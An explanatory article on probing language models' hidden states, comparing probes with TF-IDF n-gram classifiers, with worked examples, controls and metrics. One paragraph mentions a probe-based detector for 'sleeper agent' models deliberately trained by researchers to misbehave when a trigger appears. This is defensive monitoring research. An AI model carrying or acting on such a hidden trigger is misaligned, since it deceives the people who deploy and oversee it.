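# Probes of neural language models compared with TF-IDF n-gram classifiers

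## What is a probe, and what is its score taken to show?

A probe is a small classifier, or a small regression model for numerical properties, that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to predict some property of the network's input. For a language model, the input is text, and the property can be anything a person can label, such as the tense of a verb, the truth of a statement, or the sentiment of a film review. When a probe predicts the property well on new texts, researchers often conclude that the language model represents it. A much older kind of classifier predicts such labels from the text alone. It counts short runs of words or characters (n-grams) and gives rarer ones more weight (TF-IDF), and on some tasks it scores as well as the probe.

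The method took shape between 2015 and 2018. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which dealt with image recognition and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network without disturbing it. In the same year, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a single vector. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) extended the list to ten tasks, some of them grammatical. *Understanding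 Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) calls the linear probe essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a technique for decoding brain scans that neuroscientists were already using by 2006.

Probes now have practical uses too. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists recent work that probes for sentiment, hallucination, truthfulness, refusal, uncertainty and the accuracy of answers. It also uses probes to label preference data for fine-tuning. *Activations as Features* (2025) uses them to score essays.

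### From text to hidden states

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The pieces need not match the meaningful parts of a word. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives a similar example from the model GPT-3, where "linguistics" becomes "ling", "u" and "istics".

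The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table that it learned in training. At this point "bat" has the same entry in a text about baseball as in one about caves. The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, which, leaving out some rescaling steps, comes to

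hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what attention and the feed-forward network add in layer i. The vector hₖ is the token's hidden state at layer k. Early hidden states mostly reflect the token itself, while later ones contain more of its context. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 640 hidden states, so anyone probing "the model's representation" of that sentence has to specify which ones they mean.

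### The experiment, step by step

In Belinkov's notation, a model f turns a text x into a representation fₗ(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that representation to a property z. The researcher first chooses the property, which in the subject-number task of Conneau and colleagues is whether the subject of a sentence's main clause is singular or plural.

Training a probe also requires labelled texts. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labelled them with an automatic parser. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, with as many singular as plural subjects in each set. No subject noun appeared in more than one set, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising nouns. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the parser had labelled 88% correctly.

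The experimenter then runs the frozen model, whose weights no longer change, over every text and saves the hidden states. A probe needs one vector of fixed size per text, commonly either the average over all tokens or the vector of a single token, usually the last. In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. Encoders such as BERT attend in both directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) recovers a sentence's subject, verb and object from the hidden state of its full stop. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probes the reasoning that models write out before an answer, using the hidden state at the end of each step. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compares averaged and single-token vectors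 when probing Llama-3-8B for the concept of democracy.

Now the probe itself. The standard choice is logistic regression, which Alain and Bengio write as

p = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights per class, b has one constant per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, a single weight vector w is enough, and the probability of "plural" is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, and a sentence has h = (1.2, −0.5). If the probe has w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the probability of "plural" is 0.80. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training texts as well as possible, and does not change the language model.

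One reason to use such a simple classifier, given in *Activations as Features*, is the hope that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, in which case w gives a concept's direction. Another is that a powerful probe might learn the task itself. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a restricted predictor may miss information that is present but hard to extract, and Belinkov cites researchers who want the most complex probe available when the aim is to estimate how much information the hidden states contain. Conneau and colleagues used a small neural network for their main results.

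Finally, the experimenter scores the probe on held-out texts and repeats the procedure at every layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes whether an answer to a question is correct, follows the usual routine. It trains one logistic regression per layer on the last token's hidden state, chooses the best layer on a development set, and only then uses the test set. If the same texts were used both to choose the layer and to calculate the final score, the best of 32 noisy scores would look too good. Some studies train a probe for every attention head, one of the parallel units inside a layer's attention, which means 32 × 32 = 1,024 probes for the model Llama-2-7b.

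The resulting curve over layers is often the main finding. In ResNet-50, an image network, Alain and Bengio's probes got 99% of validation images wrong at the input and 31% wrong at the last block, and the error fell at almost every step between. In language models, the best layer can be in the middle. Keller and Eisenmann report work by Bürger and colleagues in which the truth of a statement was easiest to predict from the middle layers of small models. A classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing, reached 94% on test statements.

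### Reading the score

Here are eight invented test sentences with invented probe scores.

| Sentence | Subject | Score for "plural" |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark at night. | plural | 0.95 |
| The keys to the cabinet are on the table. | plural | 0.80 |
| My neighbours sold the boat. | plural | 0.65 |
| The people by the gate waited. | plural | 0.40 |
| The label on the jars came off. | singular | 0.55 |
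| The train left early. | singular | 0.30 |
| Her brother writes letters. | singular | 0.20 |
| The lamp fell over. | singular | 0.10 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers. If the probe classifies a sentence as plural whenever its score exceeds 0.5, it gets six of eight right, or 75%. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The plural sentence scores higher in 15 of the table's 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a plural and a singular sentence, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 would raise accuracy to seven in eight without changing the AUROC.

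For numerical properties, such as a sentence's length in words, the usual measure is *R²*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. If the true lengths are 4, 8 and 12 and the probe predicts 5, 8 and 11, R² is 1 − 2/32, or 0.94. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

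*Chance level* is the score a classifier can get without using the input. It is 50% accuracy for the balanced subject-number task and 0.5 for any AUROC. With uneven classes, the chance level for accuracy is the share of the largest class. Adi and colleagues sorted sentences into eight length bands, and always naming the most common band gave 20.1% accuracy. If 90 of 100 sentences had singular subjects, a probe with 90% accuracy might have learned nothing. On a small test set, guessing can also score well above or below chance level. With 100 balanced texts, random guesses score between about 40% and 60% accuracy nineteen times out of twenty.

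### From the score to a claim about the model

The usual argument from a good score runs roughly as follows:

1. A probe on the hidden states of some layer predicts the property on held-out texts, well above chance.
2. So those hidden states contain information about the property.
3. The probe is simple, so the information must already be there in a convenient form.
4. So the language model has learned to represent the property, and presumably draws on it.

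Conneau and colleagues write that if a classifier succeeds at predicting verb tense, the encoder "is storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". Adi and colleagues also argue that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, though they immediately soften this to "not encoded in a useful way". Belinkov complains that words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" often appear in this literature without a definition. This vagueness matters because the fourth step conflates claims that need different evidence.

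The first claim is that the information is *present* in the hidden state. A good score on new texts supports this directly, but it is a weak claim. Alain and Bengio point out that a network never adds information as it passes its input forward. Whatever a hidden state reveals about a text was already in the text, so a probe's score should be compared with that of a classifier that has only the text. The layers can, however, make the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as raw code. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would help someone recognize the lion in time to run.

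For some purposes, it is enough to show that the information is present. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Barez and colleagues argue that such a safety filter needs to flag danger but doesn't need to explain the mechanism behind it.

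The second claim is that the model *computed* the property, in the sense that training taught it to work the property out. Results from Conneau and colleagues give reason to doubt that a probe's accuracy is enough to support this claim. A probe predicted subject number with 90.3% accuracy from one of their encoders trained on English-French translation, and with 85.8% accuracy from the same architecture with random weights. The random encoder took trained word embeddings as input, but nearly nine tenths of the margin over chance was still there before the encoder itself learned anything. Keller and Eisenmann make this second claim when they read the truth probes as showing that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. The 94% accuracy shows that a classifier can separate true from false statements at layer 12, but not what the model did to make that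 possible.

The third claim is that the model *uses* the property when it produces its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, objects that "Decodability is not causality". To test for use, researchers change the hidden states and see how the output changes, and Belinkov's review has results on both sides. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's hidden states in the direction that a subject-number probe indicated, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states, and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. However, Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, the more a model's predictions tended to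 follow it.

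## Why must a probe be compared with a classifier that sees only the text?

Alain and Bengio's point that a network never adds information to its input has a precise mathematical form. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and hidden states R, it is

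I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden states are known, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. A label that is "plural" half the time and "singular" the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. If the hidden states allow 90% confidence in every answer, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the hidden states contain 0.53 bits of information about the label.

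Alain and Bengio's point is then a case of the *data-processing inequality*. Since R is a function of the text S,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the hidden states of a model like BERT contain exactly as much information as the text itself. Two different texts practically never produce exactly the same hidden states, so in principle one could recover the text from them. If so, no experiment is needed to find out how much information about syntax the hidden states contain, since it is the same amount as in the sentence.

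Probing can still be worthwhile because the inequality applies to the best conceivable predictor. A logistic regression trained on a few thousand texts is far from that, and the model's layers may have made the information easier for it to extract, as with the photograph of the lion. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and admit they have no rigorous definition of it. In practice, we therefore ask how much better a probe performs than a similar classifier that has only simple inputs.

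On some tasks, a probe does little better than a classifier that sees only the text. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict each word's part of speech in eleven languages, using either multilingual BERT or fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. It did better in all eleven at naming the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, but by at most 12%. When the researchers replaced fastText with word vectors learned from the task's own training data, BERT's advantage on parts of speech grew to between 7% and 31%.

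Much of a text's information can lie in which words it contains. A film review with "dull" and "tedious" in it is probably negative, and a classifier can learn this by counting words. A probe that gets 90% of reviews right may be relying on the same words, since hidden states also reveal which words are in the text. One can check this by training a count-based classifier on the same texts and labels.

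### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for this comparison. The researcher first declares a set of simple inputs O, such as the n-gram counts of each text. The *floor* is the best score that any predictor could get from O, and the *ceiling* is the best score that any predictor could get from the full input. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. For a numerical target T, Garg defines the floor as

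floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains among inputs with the same O. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is then

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the simple inputs allow, and one with U = 1 recovers all the information available from the full input. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U negative. A score at or below the floor is not by itself evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond the simple inputs.

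Here is the same invented probe, with an accuracy of 0.90, in four situations.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts are useless | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Word counts nearly suffice | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| As above, but ambiguous texts cap every predictor at 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Word counts nearly suffice, but a badly trained baseline gets only 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

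In the first row, the probe recovers 0.40 of the 0.50 available. In the second, it recovers only 0.02 of 0.12, and most of its 90% accuracy can be explained without a language model. The last row shows the effect of estimating the floor too low. Nobody can train the best possible predictor, so researchers estimate the floor with whatever classifier they have, and a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. Estimating the ceiling too low also inflates U. Setting the ceiling to 1 is cautious because it can only lower a positive U.

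Garg tested the scale where the true floor and ceiling were known. Small transformers estimated an effect from several simulated studies, and Garg used probes to look for a measure of the studies' combined precision. On noisier data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was still recovering about the same share of the information available, so the lower R² was due to the noisier data rather than a worse representation.

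Headroom can therefore shrink because the simple inputs nearly determine the target, which raises the floor, or because even the full input carries little information about it, which lowers the ceiling. Garg found large differences in the floor in real data too. Probes of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. The probes covered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

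### Six controls

Researchers had already been comparing probes with other controls for years. The table lists the main controls and the n-gram classifier, which needs only the texts and their labels.

| Control | Procedure | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predict the most common label | A good score that comes only from uneven classes | Every cue in the text |
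| Shuffled labels | Permute the labels among the texts and retrain the probe | A score that the same procedure would also give for meaningless labels | Word cues, since shuffling breaks their link to the labels too |
| Control task | Give each word a fixed random label and train the probe on those | A probe flexible enough to memorise any list of words and labels | Words that really do predict the label |
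| Random model | Train the probe on a copy of the model with random weights | Crediting training with what the architecture and word identities provide | Simple cues that training makes easier to extract |
| Input embeddings | Train the probe on the vectors in the model's look-up table | Crediting the layers with what single words reveal | Word order and phrases; knowledge that training put into the table |
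| Text-only n-gram classifier | Train a classifier on n-gram counts from the same texts | Crediting the model with what short runs of words or characters reveal | Cues outside the counts, and whether the probe uses the same cues |

Majority-class and shuffled-label baselines both estimate chance level. In a typical example from *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity, a property with two values, scored at least 0.9997 on the real labels and between 0.498 and 0.502 on shuffled ones. This is good evidence of a real relationship between hidden states and labels, but an n-gram classifier would pass the same test on a dataset with many words that predict the label.

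*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographical knowledge, uses permuted targets to put scores on a common scale. Its "probe error reduction" is 1 − (probing error / control error). If error means 1 minus accuracy, this equals (probe − control) / (1 − control), which is U with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of chance level. Garg mainly changes the floor, from chance to the score achievable from simple inputs.

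In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know whether a probe has found a property in the hidden states or has simply learned the task. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

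Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra tenth of a point on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on real tags to 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word.

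Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They point out that memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't help with random labels. I think this is right, because a hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, and a control task requires nothing else from it.

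High selectivity doesn't show that a probe detects more than an n-gram classifier could. Barez and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a linear probe that classifies film reviews using only words like "dull" could also be highly selective. The control task tests how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels. These replace the real labels, which removes the link between "dull" and a bad review.

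Researchers can adapt control tasks to other shortcuts if they know what those shortcuts might be. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes still beat the control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This control accounts for position but not for the words in the reasoning.

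The random encoder of Conneau and colleagues was an early control that did surprisingly well. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found the same with random LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. The paper's second task, CCG supertagging, assigns each word a grammatical category much more detailed than its part of speech.

| Input to the classifier | Part of speech | CCG supertags |
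|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any LSTM layer | 90.2% | 71.6% |
| Best layer of an LSTM with random weights | 93.8% | 85.4% |
| Best layer of a trained language model | 96.4% | 92.5% |

On CCG, the random network accounts for 13.8 of the 20.9 points between the word vectors and the trained model. Its layers mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the classifier learns to use the mixture. One trained network, a left-to-right language model, scored lower on CCG than the random one (83.5%).

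*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a statistical test. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper trains a probe on the real model and on B random copies of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

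With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The first experiment probed BERT for sentiment in 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The sample was small, and the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference. In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

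The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained look-up table of word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above it. The table alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing its vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers ended up scoring clearly higher than the random ones, so the model does add something. But a comparison with guessing would have credited the layers with a lot of information that was already in the word vectors.

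**Input embeddings.** There is a reason why look-up tables, even random ones, support such good probes. Suppose a text has n tokens and the token w appears c_w times. Leaving out any information about position, the average of its starting vectors is

h̄ = (1/n) Σ c_w e_w

where e_w is the vector for w. A linear probe with weights v calculates

v · h̄ = Σ (c_w / n)(v · e_w)

This probe is a word-count classifier that gives each token w the weight v · e_w. It can work even if the embeddings carry no meaning, as long as they differ between tokens. The probe can't set the weights of tens of thousands of tokens independently, because v has only as many numbers as each embedding (768 in BERT's base version). An n-gram classifier has a separate weight for every word, and often for word pairs and word fragments. It can therefore give a higher baseline than the embeddings, though trained embeddings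 have an advantage for words that are rare in the probe's training data.

### Three earlier warnings

Other researchers had already found that simple cues could explain results credited to grammar. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) challenged a common defence of probes, which is that a probe given only one word's vector can't work out a grammatical property from the rest of the sentence, so the property must already be in the vector. To test what else a single vector contains, they trained small probes on about 43,000 examples to identify a word's neighbours from among 8,282 possible words.

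Probes trained on BERT's vectors identified the next word with 62.3% accuracy and the previous word with 51.2%, each at its best layer. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. At layer 0, where the vectors don't yet include context, it was between 6% and 12%. A single vector thus contains a good part of the surrounding n-gram. These results led to the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe learns its task using only the identities of neighbouring words. For example, a probe that can tell that the previous word is "the" can guess that the current word is a noun without needing a representation of nouns.

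The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the popular finding that lower layers are best for parts of speech and middle layers for sentence structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes recovered immediate neighbours best at layers 2 and 3, and more distant words at layers 5 and 6. Probes for each task may therefore do best at the layers where the words the task depends on are easiest to recover. Kunz and Kuhlmann present this as a possibility, and their experiments don't show that probes for grammar work this way.

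The second warning is that a classifier could get most items in some test datasets right from memory. In edge probing, a probe receives the vectors of one or two spans of text and predicts a label, such as whether "Barack Obama" is a person or an organisation. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 such datasets covering ten tasks and counted the test items that could be memorised because they also appeared in the training data with a single label. These made up 98% of the items in one part-of-speech dataset and 87% in a dataset of named entities, but only 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

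They then removed these items from the test sets and compared trained encoders with random ones. The table gives their results for BERT with a linear probe on the filtered data.

| Dataset | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 81.6% | 17.4% |
| CoNLL-2003, named entities | 88.0% | 54.3% |
| SemEval, relations between nouns | 55.1% | 22.4% |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are grammatically linked | 64.5% | 63.1% |

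On the part-of-speech data, removing the memorisable items cut the accuracy of the random encoder's probe by 72% and the trained encoder's by 15%, in relative terms. Random encoders had looked competitive largely because memorising was enough to score well on the test. This result supports the use of probes, since the easy items had hidden a real advantage of the trained encoder. However, the advantage nearly disappears in the last row of the table, and on a small dataset of ambiguous pronouns, neither encoder did better than chance with a linear probe.

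*Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020) comes closest to the comparison with n-grams, although it examines a model's behaviour rather than its hidden states. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) had reported that an LSTM language model distinguishes between types of relative clause. They trained the model briefly on 20 sentences of one type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", and measured how much this reduced its surprisal on other sentences. The reduction was larger for new sentences of the same type, which they took as evidence that the model represents syntax.

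Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with an n-gram language model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it and cannot represent a clause. (A TF-IDF classifier instead assigns labels to whole texts, but both depend on short runs of words.) The n-gram model also showed a larger effect for sentences of the same type in six of the seven sentence types. One likely cue is the pair "that the", which is common in the cake sentence's type but absent from "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". Kodner and Gupta also trained the original LSTM on scrambled sentences, whose word order contained no syntax, and again found the effect in six of seven types.

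Both baselines showed weaker effects than the original LSTM, so the LSTM may well have learned something more. But the 2019 study counted any significant difference as a success, whatever its size, and by that standard Kodner and Gupta's n-gram model would count as representing syntax.

### What a strong baseline cannot prove

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a high U cannot establish that a probe has found linguistic structure, whichever baseline is used. Even a random network, the strongest baseline they review, differs from the trained model in many ways besides lacking its knowledge of grammar. For instance, the trained model may preserve more information about neighbouring words, or keep track of different ones, and a probe could beat the baseline for that reason alone. In their view, strong baselines help to estimate how hard a task is to learn from a set of vectors, but can't show what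 kind of structure those vectors contain.

Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. If probes were perfect, the gain of BERT's vectors over a word-level baseline would equal I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence S adds about the label T once the word W is known. This quantity does not depend on BERT, so the gain would be the same for any model that preserves the sentence, and would measure how much the task depends on context.

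N-gram counts have the same limits. A classifier trained on runs of up to three words can't connect a verb to a subject seven words earlier, and it can't learn that "tedious" means much the same as "dull" unless both words appear often enough in its training data. A probe might beat it by ten points because the model encodes the grammar of the sentence, or because its word vectors place "tedious" near "dull". Beating the n-gram baseline rules out the explanation that short runs of words suffice, but the researcher still has to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

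## How does a TF-IDF n-gram classifier work, and what can it see?

A count-based baseline has the same form as a linear probe, but its input is a list of weighted n-gram counts instead of a hidden state. According to *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, TF-IDF weighting originally ranked search results and later proved useful for classifying documents too.

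### From text to vector

Here are four invented film reviews with their labels:

1. The plot was dull. (negative)
2. The plot was clever. (positive)
3. The acting was dull. (negative)
4. The acting was superb. (positive)

**The classifier cuts the texts into units.** When the units are words, scikit-learn's standard tool, *TfidfVectorizer*, by default converts everything to lower case, ignores punctuation and drops single-character words. As a result, "I" and "a" disappear, "we've" becomes "we" and "ve", and a question loses its question mark.

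**The classifier lists the n-grams in its training texts.** The four reviews contain seven different words (1-grams) and seven different pairs of neighbouring words (2-grams), such as "the plot" and "was dull", so each review becomes a list of 14 numbers, one for each n-gram. An n-gram that occurs in none of the training texts has no place in the list.

**Count.** Each number starts as the count of one n-gram in the review. In real datasets, nearly all the counts are zero. In the guide's example, 10,000 emails contain about 100,000 different words in total, and a single email uses 100 to 1,000 of them.

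**Weight the counts.** Words like "the" occur in almost every English text, and their high counts would drown out rarer words that reveal more. Multiplying each count by an *inverse document frequency* corrects for this. In scikit-learn's default version, it is

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where N is the number of training texts and df(t) is the number of them that contain the n-gram t. With four texts, only four values are possible.

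| Texts containing the n-gram | Calculation | idf |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ln(5/5) + 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | ln(5/4) + 1 | 1.22 |
| 2 | ln(5/3) + 1 | 1.51 |
| 1 | ln(5/2) + 1 | 1.92 |

So "the" gets a weight of 1.00, "dull" 1.51 and "clever" 1.92. The range is wider in larger datasets. With 100,000 training texts, a word in half of them gets 1.69 and a word in only one gets 11.82. The weight depends on how rare the n-gram is, not on the labels, so a misspelling that occurs once gets the maximum. The classifier must learn from the labels which rare strings are useful.

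The ones inside the fraction have the same effect as an extra text that contains every n-gram once, which prevents division by zero. The 1 at the end ensures that n-grams found in every text still have a nonzero weight. The guide gives a different formula, ln(N / (1 + df)), as the standard textbook version, which would give a word found in all four reviews a value of −0.22. Two studies that both report a "TF-IDF baseline" may therefore have weighted their n-grams somewhat differently.

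The final step scales each vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we count only single words, the first review has the entries 1 ("the"), 1.51 ("plot"), 1 ("was") and 1.51 ("dull"). Its length is √(1 + 2.28 + 1 + 2.28) = 2.56, so the scaled entries are 0.39, 0.59, 0.39 and 0.59. Without this step, long texts would tend to get more extreme scores than short ones just because they contain more words.

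### From vector to label

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, as in a typical probe, with the score w·x + b for a text's vector x. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

Here yᵢ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The sum is small when the scores fit the labels. The first term penalises large weights. There are often more n-grams than training texts, so without this penalty a classifier could fit every training label by giving large weights to strings that occur only once. A smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

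A linear support vector machine is a common alternative that also learns one weight per n-gram. It replaces each logarithm with max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is zero for any text on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. As a result, only texts that are misclassified or close to the boundary influence the weights.

A logistic regression trained on the single words of the four reviews, with C = 1, gives these weights and b = 0.09:

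| Word | Reviews containing it | idf | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 1.51 | −0.52 |
| clever | 1 | 1.92 | +0.30 |
| superb | 1 | 1.92 | +0.30 |
| the | 4 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| was | 4 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| plot | 2 | 1.51 | −0.02 |
| acting | 2 | 1.51 | −0.02 |

The three words that reveal the label have by far the largest weights. "Plot" has the same idf as "dull" but a weight near zero, because it occurs once in each class. Given the new review "The ending was dull", the classifier ignores "ending" because it has no weight for that word, and scales the values of the other three words to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.73. The score is −0.32, which means a 42% probability that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it negative.

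Anyone can sort such a table to see which strings predict the label. This is harder with a probe, whose weights belong to the numbered coordinates of a hidden state. Sorting the table can also reveal problems with a dataset. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* uses about 18,000 posts from online newsgroups on 20 topics, and by default the posts include headers, signatures and quotations from other posts. A classifier could predict the topic from the names of a few frequent posters, and those names would then be near the top of the sorted table.

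The weights can understate how important a cue is. If "was dull" and "dull" always occur together, the penalty makes the classifier split the weight equally between them. Feature hashing, a memory-saving variant, assigns n-grams to columns by a formula and doesn't store their names, so the table can't be read.

### Words, characters and sub-word pieces

The units of an n-gram need not be words. The word "vanished", from the sentence "The ship vanished", is split here in four ways. The two sub-word splits are only illustrations, because the actual pieces depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

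| Unit | What the classifier counts | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Word | vanished | Topic and function words |
| Character (2-4-grams) | va, an, ni … van, ani … shed | Endings, stems and spelling |
| "BPE" token (multilingual BERT's tokenizer) | van, ished | The pieces that multilingual BERT receives |
| SentencePiece token (XLM-R's tokenizer) | vanish, ed | The pieces that XLM-R receives |

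Word counts capture topic well, since a text containing "goalkeeper" is probably about sport. They also include function words like "the", "not" and "of". Many text classification recipes remove these as "stop words", but the scikit-learn guide warns that they can help predict things like writing style or personality. Whole-word counts treat "vanish" and "vanished" as unrelated words. This weakness matters more in a language like Russian, where nouns, adjectives and verbs each have many forms.

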